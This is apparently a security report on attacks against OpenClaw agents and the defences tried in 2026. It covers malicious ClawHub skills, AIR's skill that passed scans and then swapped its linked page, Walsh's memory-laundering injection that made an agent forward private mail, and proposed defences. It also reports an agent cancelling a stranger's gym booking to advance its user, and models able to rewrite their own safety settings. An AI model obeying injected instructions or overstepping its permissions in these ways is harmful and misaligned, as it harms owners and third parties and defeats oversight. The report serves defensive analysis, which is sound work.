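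By the end of May, the developers were testing an intermediate "auto" mode, described in OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*. "YOLO" is their name for running commands without asking. In auto mode, commands on the allowlist run immediately, and a second language model reviews the rest. This reviewer can approve a low-risk command for one run only, and must pass anything doubtful to the owner. The owner can choose a stronger model for the reviews than for the agent.

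This should reduce the number of prompts, though the post gives no figures for the reduction or for how often the reviewer makes mistakes. The mode was optional, and the developers did not change the default. The mode covers only shell commands, so it would not have stopped AgentWorm from editing AGENTS.md.

### A check before every tool call

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader check that intercepts the agent's tool calls, including those that read and write files. It has four layers. An allowlist lets known safe operations through. A "semantic judge" looks for disguised intent, such as an encoded command. A list of patterns covers known attack techniques, though the paper gives the number of patterns as 35 in one place and more than 55 in another. The last layer blocks high-risk tools that would run outside a sandbox.

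The program combines the results into a risk level. It runs low-risk calls and blocks critical ones by default. Under the strict policy in the experiment, calls of medium risk or higher wait for a person to approve them, and the program refuses them if nobody answers in time.

Shan and colleagues tried 47 attack scenarios on six backend models, with and without the added check. The table's last column compares the number of attacks the check stopped with the number that got through without it.

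| Backend model | Blocked without the check | Blocked with the check | Stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 of 15 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 of 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 of 39 |

The check barely hardened the system for most models, although Shan and colleagues write that it does so significantly. Across all six models, it stopped 18 of the 156 attacks that had got through, or about 12 per cent. Choosing Claude over DeepSeek made a difference of 66 percentage points, while the check added between 2 and 17.

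In the scenario closest to this report's subject, a document contained hidden instructions to send the computer's environment variables to an outside server. Claude and Qwen refused with and without the check. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried out the instructions both times, even though the patterns were supposed to cover data sent over the network. None of the six attack categories involved an instruction that spreads between agents.

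The paper also reports that agents resisted only 17 per cent of "sandbox escapes". This doesn't contradict AgentWorm's result, because the sandbox in these tests was an ordinary folder that the agent was supposed to stay in, and the researchers recorded attempts to leave it but did not block them. OpenClaw's container enforces the boundary regardless of the model's output, and Shan and colleagues recommend containers or virtual machines for that reason.

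Shan and colleagues calculated the figures with the check by adding the attacks it newly stopped to those that had failed without it, rather than by measuring a protected agent directly. However, GPT's behaviour in the document test varied between the two conditions. They left tests with human operators in real deployments to future work, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when a tired owner has to answer the prompts.

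### A rule for saved text

Shan and colleagues' program judges each tool call separately, so it can miss an attack made of harmless-looking steps, such as AgentWorm. Zha and Wang designed a defence against the whole sequence they had identified in their own attacks. For a file *f*, the forbidden pattern is

*W*(*f*, *t*₁), then *R*(*f*, *t*₂), then *A*(*t*₃), with *t*₁ < *t*₂ < *t*₃

Here *W* means writing text that may come from an attacker, *R* means reading that text into the model's context, and *A* means taking a high-risk action, such as running a command, changing a configuration or messaging another agent. The steps can be weeks apart.

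The harness enforces this with labels. When Ana's agent reads the web page about street parties, the harness marks the session as contaminated. The agent can still summarise the page and save the summary, but the harness labels the saved file as untrusted and blocks the model from reading it while the model can take high-risk actions. A program that only checks the file's format can still open the file, because the program returns a short result rather than the text.

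Files that load automatically have stricter rules. The agent can't change its core instructions while running, so AgentWorm's edit to AGENTS.md would fail. Notes for long-term memory first go into a waiting area that the model doesn't load. To be moved into memory by the harness, a note must have an approved format, source and scope, carry little authority and have an expiry date. A note that the garden club meets on Tuesdays could pass, but an instruction to end every party list with a certain link could not.

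When a stranger's message arrives for the first time, there is no earlier write to block, so the harness lets the model read it. The harness then refuses high-risk actions or asks the owner about them until the session is reset or a check outside the model clears the label.

Zha and Wang prove that no attacker's text can complete the forbidden sequence through any series of files or agents. In the proof's two cases, the harness blocks the read if the text comes from a saved file and blocks the action if the text comes directly from outside.

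The theorem assumes that the harness detects every relevant read and every high-risk action, and that it can distinguish clean files from outside ones at the start. It also assumes that everything a contaminated model writes gets a label, that labels survive restarts and file renames, and that the model can't remove labels itself. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, and the hard part is building a harness that meets them. An agent with shell access could copy a file without the harness detecting it. Zha and Wang acknowledge that programs with such direct access would need extra enforcement by the operating system or a container.

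The proof also assumes that every high-risk action in a contaminated session is refused, but the design lets the owner approve such actions. If Ana approves a harmful one by mistake, the sequence can still complete.

Read strictly, the rule would require her approval for almost every answer her agent gives in the group, because Ben's remark about the tables is outside text and a reply to the group is a message to other people and their agents. Zha and Wang write that legitimate work continued without disruption, but they don't say how many tasks they tried or how often the harness asked for approval.

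They tested the defence on one of their three frameworks, where it blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated. They withheld information about the delay it causes and its detailed policies until the developers had time to respond.

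## March to June 2026: malicious skills that passed the scans

Attackers kept publishing malicious skills on ClawHub after the marketplace began scanning uploads in February. Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the marketplace's scans had not blocked. It reported all five, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the publishers' accounts.

| Skill | What it did | Scan result in mid-May |
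|---|---|---|
| TradingView assistant for Macs | Led to an infostealer | Pass |
| TradingView indicator assistant | Led to an infostealer | No verdict |
| omnicogg | Led to the infostealer AMOS | Clean from VirusTotal, unclear from ClawScan |
| money-radar | Gave financial advice with paid links | Not blocked, exact verdict not reported |
| letssendit | Had agents pool cryptocurrency | Not blocked, exact verdict not reported |

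These five cases aren't enough to calculate how often the scans fail, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many malicious ones the scans stopped in those months. ClawScan rated 206 listed skills malicious on 31 May, but that count excludes those ClawHub had already deleted, and nobody knows how many malicious skills the scans missed besides these five. Counting only the 206 and the five would give a failure rate of 5 / 211, or 2.4 per cent.

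Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks. The article recommends several of the company's products, including one from Koi, which named ClawHavoc. Unit 42 therefore has a reason to emphasise failures, but OpenClaw deleted all five skills, which suggests that it accepted the findings.

### The ClawHavoc method again

On 17 May, one account published two skills for users of TradingView, a website for financial charts. Both used ClawHavoc's false prerequisite and again led Mac users through a text-sharing site to an infostealer. Unit 42 found that the malware differed from AMOS, the program in many of the earlier skills, and came from a new server. New skills also continued to use the old server, which was still active more than three months after researchers first exposed it.

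This failure is the hardest to excuse. More than 300 ClawHavoc skills had already followed the same pattern, and the false prerequisite was in readable text. VirusTotal's antivirus engines could detect little in the package because the malware was elsewhere, but ClawScan used a language model to read the instructions. ClawHub's automated audit still passed one of the two skills.

The timing makes the failure look a little less serious. Unit 42 recorded the results in mid-May, so the skills had been online for a few days at most. ClawHub rescanned active skills daily and might have caught them later, but that would not have helped anyone who followed the setup step on the first day.

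Unit 42 describes the user as taking this step in one passage and the agent in another. It doesn't report a case of either.

More reports of infostealer skills followed in June, but they appear to concern the same discovery by Unit 42, so they are not good evidence of a further wave. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported two Mac infostealers on 25 June, which matches Unit 42's count. Another report dates the discovery of five malicious skills to June, but it lists the same threats Unit 42 had found.

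### A file too large to scan

The software-security company JFrog had already exposed omnicogg on 6 March, in *Anatomy of a Deception* (Cohen, 2026). The skill was advertised as a single connection to Reddit, Steam, Spotify, GitHub, Discord and YouTube, and the owner was asked for account keys to all of them. It contained no program to provide this connection, and the software package it tried to install did not exist.

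A README file contained the malicious command, disguised as installation instructions for Macs. The publisher had padded the file with meaningless characters to about 22 megabytes, and opening it could crash a web browser. One website that displays skills showed only the other two files, so even a careful reader there would not have known the README existed.

Cohen attributes the missed detection to the file's size. Scanners often skip or cut off very large files to save time and money, so they would have checked the small files but not reached the command. This is an inference, since he doesn't report testing a version without the padding, but it fits the results. ClawHub's scanner rated the skill a medium risk, probably because the skill requested account keys. None of the 65 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the file, and another scanner, ClawDex, rated the skill benign.

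Cohen describes the command as buried in the file, but Unit 42 found it at the start, followed by the padding. If Unit 42 is right, a scanner that read only the first page would have read the command. ClawHub could also refuse to list text files of that size, since a legitimate skill has little need for one.

In mid-May, more than two months after JFrog's article identified omnicogg as malware, people could still download it, and VirusTotal still rated it clean. Unit 42 writes that ClawScan's audit was in review but includes a screenshot showing a pass. By then the scan results mattered less than the failure to remove known malware. Cohen doesn't say whether JFrog notified ClawHub.

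He reports more than 5,000 downloads in 19 days, though O'Reilly had shown in January how easily a publisher could inflate that number.

### Financial advice with paid links

The money-radar skill compared banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. If a user in Singapore asked for a cheap way to send money abroad, the skill would have the agent fetch a product list from a server the publisher controlled. The list had about 60 products in eight categories, and each product had a referral link that identified the publisher as the source of the customer. The agent would then recommend a product from the list and include its link.

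The skill's instructions, written in Chinese, stated that the links tracked the referrer and that the agent should always use them. The cousin would learn this if she read SKILL.md, but in the chat she would see only what looked like impartial advice. Unit 42 contrasts this with older affiliate fraud, which replaces a link someone was already about to click. This skill also produced the recommendation that led to the click.

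The publisher could edit the list to promote whichever company paid the most, without updating the skill. Unit 42 doesn't report that this happened, that the products were bad or that the publisher earned anything. The best evidence of bad faith is that Unit 42 links the server's web domain to earlier "paste-jacking" campaigns, in which a web page secretly replaces the text a visitor copies.

### A cryptocurrency pool

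The letssendit skill contained instructions for agents to send SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, to a wallet controlled by the skill's operator. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token called SENDIT before giving any to the agents. The token would then go on public sale on a trading site.

The operator benefits from buying first because the price rises with each purchase. For example, suppose the first thousand tokens cost $10 and each further thousand costs $10 more than the last. The operator buys two thousand for 10 + 20 = $30. Other people then buy eight thousand for 30 + 40 + … + 100 = $520. If the operator then sells two thousand back on the same price scale, the operator receives 100 + 90 = $190, a profit of $160, and the price of the other buyers' tokens falls.

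Unit 42 could see the skill's instructions, which directed agents to put money into the operator's wallet. It also writes that agents did pool money and that the operator used different wallets for "multiple confirmed launches", but it publishes no transactions, agent counts or sums that would let others check this.

The rest of Unit 42's account is an inference about what the operator could do next. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the operator could sell at their expense. The published evidence is too thin to support Unit 42's conclusion that this was a documented pump-and-dump, a fraud in which someone drives up a price and then sells. The evidence does justify removing the skill, because an agent that sends its owner's money to a stranger is dangerous even if the token never goes on sale.

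### Who benefits from an instruction

Money-radar and letssendit are hard to call malware. As Unit 42 describes them, the agent followed readable instructions to recommend a link or make a payment, as it also does with useful skills, and neither skill had to break into a computer or steal a password.

The same instruction can be honest or harmful, as with Garden Diary's weekly email. A travel skill that openly earns a commission on hotel bookings could give its agent almost the same instructions as money-radar. A skill that collects each neighbour's share of the cost of the party tables would send everyone's money to one person, as letssendit did, but the neighbours would have agreed to it.

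The harm depends on who benefits and what the owner knows, which a scanner can only partly detect. It can find a referral link in a file but can't determine whether the list omits a better product or whether an operator plans to sell early. In Unit 42's account, the main victims of letssendit would be token buyers who had never installed the skill. Marketplace rules would probably work better than malware scans in such cases. ClawHub could ban skills that send users' money to the publisher and require publishers to disclose referral income, without having to prove fraud.

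### A harmless skill and a changed page

In June, the security company AIR showed that a skill could pass every scan and become dangerous later without any change to its files. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo described the test on 22 June in AIR's report *The Story of Skills*. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compares their account with the public traces on GitHub.

AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, had the agent interview the user about her brand and then build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. Before the interview, the agent had to check that the software for Stitch was installed. The skill instructed it to treat an online documentation page as authoritative, install anything missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest guide to a new tool could contain the same instructions. The page's web address was deceptive because it included the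 name of Google's product but belonged to AIR.

AIR submitted the skill to a public GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars. It was accepted after a few days, so it appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

At first, the address led to Google's real documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner AIR tried, including tools from Cisco and NVIDIA and the scanners built into skills.sh, a directory of skills, marked the skill safe. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

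The planting list in the Garden Diary example had the same weakness, since its owner could replace it after the scan. The TradingView skills also kept their malware outside the package, but they contained a suspicious setup step, whereas AIR's skill looked like good engineering. A quality review in Tessl's *brand-landingpage* gave AIR's skill 94 per cent and cited the instruction to rely on the documentation as a strength.

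### AIR's claims and what others could check

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of all of them. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed these claims and that AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* gives the same account in much the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation.

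Public counters support the reported scale of the installations. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed 27,500 installs on 7 July, and Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed 30,624 on 29 July. The two may draw on the same data, and a publisher can inflate the counts, but the rise suggests that people kept installing the skill after AIR revealed what it was.

Installing a skill doesn't mean that an agent ran the script. The Hacker News reports that AIR counted agents by the email addresses the script sent back. If so, and if skills.sh counted most installations, AIR's figure of about 26,000 agents would mean that about 95 per cent of the 27,500 installations led to the script being run. That is implausibly high, because each user would have had to use the skill after AIR changed the page, and each backend model would have had to follow the new instructions. AIR's figure is more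 likely to be a count of installations, unless many people installed the skill by routes that skills.sh didn't count.

The claim of full control has less support. The script sent only one email address, so it doesn't show how many models would have run a more obviously harmful script. The damage would also have depended on each agent's permissions.

The method itself is well supported. Hoppe found the skill's file still online in September, with AIR's address in it. The Hacker News also reports that the security company Trail of Bits bypassed the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh three weeks before AIR's report. Trail of Bits concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes, while a scanner checks only the package it receives.

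A near-copy of the skill from AIR's main test had appeared on ClawHub by April, although the test itself did not use ClawHub. Implexa's *Brand Landing Page Designer* reproduces the copy's text. The copy has the same internal name as AIR's skill, almost the same setup steps and a different imitation of Google's address. Its uploader is unknown.

ClawScan rated the copy suspicious on 19 April, according to ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026). The review found that the agent might install software and request an account key, neither of which the listing declared. It advised users to verify the source of the software but did not mention that the documentation address wasn't Google's. So at least one scanner produced a useful warning about this design, but ClawScan gave the same rating to more than a third of the marketplace.

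SiliconANGLE reports that AIR also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. Someone could attack these add-ons through those sources, but most of the add-ons may be legitimate.

### The NVIDIA partnership

On 1 June, three weeks before AIR's report, ClawHub announced a partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA. OpenClaw says that under the new process, ClawHub checks every new version of a skill before publishing it. In February, ClawHub had scanned skills in the background after publishing them.

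Three scanners first examine the skill. One searches for dangerous code patterns, VirusTotal looks for malware, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for risks specific to agents. SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model to find hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between what a skill claims to do and what it does. SkillSpector's categories also include sending data to outside parties, as ClawHub's *landing-page-generator* shows. ClawScan, which is now an agent, receives all three results and the publisher's moderation history and gives the final verdict.

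The earlier ClawScan was a single prompted agent. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a technical report from May 2026, argued that simple prompts to a language model are not enough to understand the nuances of a skill's instructions. The new process gives the model more evidence. ClawHub also began using GPT-5.5 for these scans. The April review of the near-copy had used the smaller GPT-5 mini.

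Every skill also receives a Skill Card that lists its publisher, origin, abilities and scan results. ClawHub verifies this information instead of relying on the publisher's description. A card for letssendit could have shown an owner that the skill sends cryptocurrency.

SkillSpector's findings appear as advice and can't block a skill by themselves. This is sensible, because it flagged 32,856 of the 67,453 skills in OpenClaw's data, or 48.7 per cent. It flagged only 14 of the 206 that ClawScan rated malicious. The share rated malicious was therefore

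14 / 32,856 = 0.04 per cent

among the skills that SkillSpector flagged, and

192 / 34,597 = 0.55 per cent

among those it did not. A skill with a SkillSpector warning was about 13 times less likely to receive a malicious verdict than one without.

OpenClaw explains that the scanners detect different things. VirusTotal, which recognises known malware, flagged 150 of the 206, while SkillSpector flags risky abilities that legitimate skills may also have. This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison is partly circular because ClawScan uses VirusTotal's result in its own verdict. To measure any scanner's accuracy, someone would have to determine independently which skills were malicious.

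### What the new checks could catch

OpenClaw doesn't report testing the new process on Unit 42's five skills or on AIR's. The table shows what the checks could find in each case, based on how they work.

| Case | What the checks could find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| TradingView skills | The false prerequisite | Malware on the outside server |
| omnicogg | The malicious command, if they read the large file | The command, if they skip the file |
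| money-radar | The outside product list and referral links | Biased advice and later changes to the list |
| letssendit | Payments to the operator's wallet | The operator's plans for the token |
| AIR's skill | Software installation based on an outside page | Later changes to the page |

The new process helps most with the TradingView skills, whose false prerequisite was in plain text and matched a known pattern. It could also flag money-radar and letssendit as risky, though a person may have to decide whether they are acceptable. Whether it helps with omnicogg depends on the scanners' size limits, which OpenClaw doesn't give.

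AIR's method is the hardest for the new process to stop. NVIDIA's scanner, presumably SkillSpector, was among those that had marked the skill safe. A scanner can at least warn that a skill depends on an outside page. Snyk had a rule for this by September, when it rated a different Stitch skill a medium risk for relying on unofficial software and outside instructions, according to skills.sh's *stitch-setup* (2026). Yet on 2 December Tessl still listed AIR's skill with a clean result from Snyk, possibly from a scan that predated the rule.

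The Hacker News advises owners to pin the version of each skill they install and to limit the agent's permissions. Pinning would not have stopped AIR, because the skill's files never changed. A sandbox without network access would have prevented the script's download. OpenClaw can also require the owner's approval before the agent runs a command, and a skill can't turn off this requirement by telling the agent not to bother her. The owner would still have to notice that the software was not coming from Google.

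## August to December 2026: OpenClaw 2.0 and the protections now in place

An OpenClaw agent can reject an injected instruction and still act on it days later. Walsh's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* describes how this happened in a test at the security company IronCore Labs. He ran the test in early April and presented it in August at the security conference DEF CON. At the end of August, the project released OpenClaw 2.0, which changed how agents store memories and how people share them.

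### Rejected emails that stayed in memory

Walsh had an OpenClaw agent, running on a model he calls ChatGPT 5.4, summarise a test mailbox every hour. He then sent emails that used a long list of known injection techniques to try to make the agent forward private mail. The direct attempts all failed. The agent often warned its user that a message looked like an injection, and when it was unsure it let the user decide.

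Walsh credits both the harness and the model. OpenClaw encloses each email in labels that contain a random code, tells the model to ignore instructions inside them, and removes hidden text and imitation labels from the email. He also cites OpenAI's own figures, in which the model's injection detection rate rose from 80 to 99.8 per cent in one version. At that rate, about one attack in 500 would work.

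But the agent also copied parts of the rejected emails into its daily notes, without the labels or its own warnings. MITRE had found in February that OpenClaw stored text with no trust level. Walsh's test showed that a warning can disappear even after the model has recognised an attack.

The hourly job didn't load the daily notes, so the text had to reach a file that it did load. An optional process called dreaming collects recurring facts from the notes every few days and writes them to MEMORY.md, which the scheduled jobs loaded. Walsh repeated one false statement, about who owned an email address, in several emails over several days. He rarely needed more than four emails to get such a statement accepted as fact. In this case dreaming wasn't needed, because the hourly job itself saved the statement in the daily notes, MEMORY.md and USER.md after the third email.

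From then on, the agent treated the attacker's address as its owner's. Without the owner's approval, it obeyed an email from that address, set up forwarding of the owner's other mail to the attacker, and left the attacker's messages out of its summaries. According to the documentation for a later release, MEMORY.md is limited to private sessions but USER.md is not, so the statement would probably still have reached the hourly job.

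OpenAI's figure doesn't cover this kind of attack. If each email had an independent chance of 1 in 500, four emails would succeed with a probability of

1 − (499/500)⁴ = 0.008

or 0.8 per cent. The calculation treats every email as a fresh attempt, whereas the agent's memory combined them.

Walsh doesn't give the number of trials, so the success rate is unknown. He also mentions no reply or fix from OpenClaw. Unlike a real attacker, he could read the agent's logs to see why his first orders failed. An attentive owner might have noticed the suspicious emails in the hourly summaries. When Walsh played the victim, he deleted the emails and considered the matter closed, but traces of them remained in the transcripts and notes.

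He thinks a company agent that reads everyone's mail without reporting on each message would be easier to deceive. An attacker could email the same claim once to each of several employees. Each employee would see one odd email, while the agent would see the claim repeatedly. He didn't test this.

Walsh also writes that every earlier demonstration he examined used an older or open-source model, or didn't name one. Experiments by Wang and colleagues did include GPT-5.4, but the team planted the text directly or through the user's own chat channel. Walsh shows how a stranger can get text into the memory of an agent that uses a strong model.

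### Easier installation

OpenClaw calls version 2.0, also numbered 2026.8.1, by far the largest update in its history. It contains more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 933 contributors, about half of all the pull requests the project had ever merged. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to installation, memory, skills, plugins and security.

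A new owner no longer has to configure much before the first conversation. The setup program looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, account keys and local models already on the computer. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026), the program checks that the chosen model can answer before it saves the credential. It also stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication, which should prevent more open gateways like those Jamieson O'Reilly found in January.

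Easier installation also makes the default settings more important. In January, Steinberger advised most non-technical people not to install OpenClaw. Version 2.0 removes much of the difficulty that kept them away, and owners who skip configuration will probably keep the project's defaults.

### Shared sessions

Before version 2.0, a second person couldn't easily take over an agent's work without losing what the agent had learned. Now Ana can share the session in which her agent is planning the street party, and let Ben read it, suggest changes, work in a draft or take part directly.

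Session ownership and visibility settings help people work together, but they don't protect one user from another. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, in a copy from 23 November, describes them as "usability features, not security boundaries". The project's earlier rule of one trusted group per gateway still applies, but version 2.0 makes it much easier to invite someone to a gateway.

Sharing also gives one person's text a new way to influence another person's work. Each session has an assigned owner, whose personal instructions can apply even when someone else is writing. If Ana assigns the session to Ben, the agent may follow Ben's instructions while answering Ana. Agents can also change the owner if their tool settings allow it. Reassignment gives the new owner no extra access, so the likely harm is confusion about whose wishes the agent is following.

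### Credentials and containers

In a shared installation, OpenClaw keeps each person's model credentials in private records in a database on the gateway's computer. Other users can't select them for themselves. But OpenClaw describes this as a convenience within one trust domain, not as isolation from administrators or from code running under the gateway's user account.

That limit matters more than whether the database is encrypted. Encryption would protect the file on a stolen disk, but it would do much less against an infostealer or a misled agent on the running computer, because OpenClaw must be able to use the credentials there. Help Net Security reports one unencrypted store, a partial transcript that OpenClaw keeps in the browser profile to open the page faster. Someone else on a shared computer might be able to read it.

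Version 2.0 can also move coding work to a temporary cloud machine. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that this machine holds no permanent credentials for models, GitHub or cloud services, only temporary ones that expire after ten minutes, and that the full transcript stays on the gateway. An attacker who took over the machine through an injected instruction would find much less to steal than on Ana's laptop, but could still damage the work in progress.

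The sandbox was still off by default in September. When an owner turns it on, the standard container has no administrator rights, and its system files are read-only. If a tool call inside the container is set to run on the owner's computer instead, OpenClaw rejects it.

Root.cz's *OpenClaw 2.0 míří do firem* compares OpenClaw with NanoClaw, a similar but simpler agent program that uses Docker containers for isolation from the start. The article presents Docker support as new in OpenClaw 2.0, which is misleading because Zhang and colleagues had already tested OpenClaw's container sandbox in the spring. The important difference is that NanoClaw's isolation is on by default, whereas OpenClaw owners have to know that the setting exists.

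Root.cz doesn't discuss the drawbacks of NanoClaw's approach, but the inconveniences of OpenClaw's own sandbox give some idea of them. Containers also can't protect what the owner deliberately connects to the agent. An agent needs access to a mailbox to summarise it, and Walsh's attack misused that access.

### Five routes and their defaults

The table shows the protections in place at the end of 2026, based mainly on OpenClaw's documentation from September to November. Some details about skills come from earlier releases.

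| Route | Main protection | On by default? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a skill | ClawHub's scans and warnings | Yes, but some outside skills are unscanned | Scans caught known malware, but five malicious skills got past the earlier process |
| Later changes to a skill | Exact versions and new checks on updates | Partly | AIR changed an outside page without changing the skill |
| Messages from other agents | Sender checks and labels for untrusted text | Yes, but agents on one gateway can message each other | Direct injections failed in Walsh's test |
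| Saved memory | Source records and a command to forget | Available, but the owner has to act | Walsh's attack worked before version 2.0 |
| Tool permissions | Sandbox and approval of commands | No | The sandbox stopped AgentWorm in every trial |

### Installing a skill

Since its June partnership with NVIDIA, ClawHub has scanned each new version of a skill before publishing it. OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the developers' guidance, calls the results strong signals but not a guarantee. ClawScan's published ratings date from the day before the June process was announced, so they can't show how much it helped.

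OpenClaw has a second check on the owner's computer. A March release note, copied in NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, describes a stricter rule for plugins and for the extra software that some skills need. OpenClaw refuses the installation if its scanner finds a critical danger or the scan fails, unless the owner overrides the refusal. Refusing after a failed scan is a sensible default, because an attacker gains nothing by making the scan crash. The rule might not help with a file like omnicogg's, which was so large that scanners probably skipped it, because OpenClaw would not detect a failure if its scanner skipped the file and reported success.

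In July, OpenClaw's installation command also had an option for acknowledging ClawHub's risk warning. The option makes sense for an owner who has read the warning, but an agent that runs shell commands without approval might use it on its owner's behalf. It is unclear from the command's documentation whether anything prevents this.

Owners can also install skills listed on skills.sh, the directory that carried AIR's test skill. ClawHub finds the matching files on GitHub, and OpenClaw labels them "Not scanned by ClawHub". The label helps owners who want to avoid unscanned skills, but it would have made little difference with AIR's skill, which had passed every scanner AIR tried.

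### Later changes to a skill

When an owner installs a skill from skills.sh, ClawHub selects an exact commit, a saved state of the files on GitHub. If Ben publishes Garden Diary there and later adds a line to it, Ana's copy doesn't change until she updates it. Releasing a new version of a skill doesn't remove its "Not scanned" label.

The July documentation lists separate commands for updating a ClawHub skill and for verifying a particular version. The update command has an option for acknowledging a risk. These commands give a careful owner a chance to notice that a publisher has replaced a harmless skill with a dangerous one. An owner who updates all skills at once and accepts every warning benefits much less.

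None of this covers text that a skill fetches while it runs, such as Garden Diary's planting list or the page AIR replaced. The remaining protection is the tool permissions, which limit what the agent can do in response to that text.

### Messages from other agents

According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels in October still defaulted to the pairing code for unknown senders, the group allowlist and, usually, the mention requirement. The exceptions are a few workspace channels, where every member of the workspace is trusted.

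The checks on senders should make it harder for an outbreak to reach new groups, but the AgentWorm trials probably bypassed them. The evidence for the labels around untrusted text is somewhat better, because Walsh's email attacks failed. But his test can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the strong model he used, and owners with weaker models may get less protection.

By default, agents outside a sandbox can still read and message each other's sessions within one gateway. According to OpenClaw's trust model, sandboxing an agent limits what it can read but doesn't stop other agents from reading its transcripts. If Ana sandboxes the agent that handles the neighbours' group and leaves her private agent unrestricted, the private agent can still read the strangers' text in the group transcript. The project's security audit lists these settings as information and raises a warning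 only if it finds signs that the users don't all trust each other.

By default, an agent with the messaging tool can also send messages to other conversations and other chat services, so an instruction that arrives on WhatsApp could spread through Slack. This can increase *n* in the earlier formula *R* = *n* × *p*. If an infected agent reaches five new agents in one group and 10 per cent of them comply, *R* is 0.5 and the outbreak fades. If it posts in four such groups, it reaches 20 agents, *R* is 2 and the outbreak grows. OpenClaw has a setting that confines messages to the current service or conversation, but the owner has to turn it on.

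### Saved memory

Version 2.0 makes an agent's memory more active and easier to inspect. A personal blog post, *OpenClaw 2.0 Makes Installation Easy*, describes the changes in the most detail. The agent consolidates its memories in the background by default. An optional feature searches the agent's past private sessions and adds material to long-term memory with a note of the source. The owner can see which sessions contributed to a memory, exclude sources, and delete memories derived from particular content.

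These tools address part of the problem Walsh found. In his test, deleting an email left traces of it in memory. With a record of sources, an owner could trace a strange memory entry back to a stranger's email and remove the entry, but she would have to notice it first. The command to forget also leaves the original session in place and wouldn't undo a change to a script, such as the one that forwarded the mail.

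According to the same blog post, recurring work habits can become new skills after an automated review, and the agent can then apply them without asking. Elsewhere, the post describes learned skills as proposals that wait for someone to accept them. The two statements may refer to different settings. If the first is right, an attacker could plant a habit that becomes a skill without passing through ClawHub, much like the weather skill in *Taming OpenClaw*. But OpenClaw's documentation lists commands for reviewing, archiving and restoring learned skills.

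Walsh recommends that developers keep the untrusted label on any summary of untrusted text and hold new memories in a queue until the user approves them. Wang and colleagues' test of an approval rule suggests that such a queue would stop most malicious changes. Walsh also recommends that owners regularly review the memory files and give the agent read-only access wherever it doesn't need to write.

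Version 2.0 also has an incognito mode, off by default, that keeps a conversation out of the transcripts and automatic memory on disk. Help Net Security points out that tools can still write files in this mode, so it wouldn't stop an injection that makes the agent edit AGENTS.md.

### Tool permissions

OpenClaw runs shell commands on the owner's computer without asking, which its developers call an intentional choice. They also tell owners in *Security*, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape." That fairly describes the checks on who can contact the agent, but it is too reassuring about prompt injection because the sandbox, the strongest limit on a manipulated model, is off by default.

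Joseph Perry took a harsher view in an opinion piece on 11 November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026). Companies use the term "privileged access" for accounts with unusually broad powers, and it fits OpenClaw with the default settings.

Limits also fail if the agent can remove them. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, a vulnerability record from before version 2.0, describes how this could happen. The developers kept a list of settings the model was not allowed to change, but they maintained it by hand and it fell behind as they added new settings. A misled model with access to the owner's configuration tool could therefore save unsafe changes, including changes to how commands run and where credentials go. A list of settings the model was allowed to change would have been safer,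 because any setting the developers forgot to add would have stayed locked.

An agent with broad permissions can also cause harm without an attacker. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quotes an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that found a flaw in an Australian gym's booking site. The site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this by cancelling the place of the first person on the waiting list, which moved its user from fourth to third. A container with no network access would have prevented this, but the agent then couldn't have booked anything either. The user needed a chance to refuse the cancellation. OpenClaw's approval system for shell commands might not have provided one, because an agent can also use a website through its browser.
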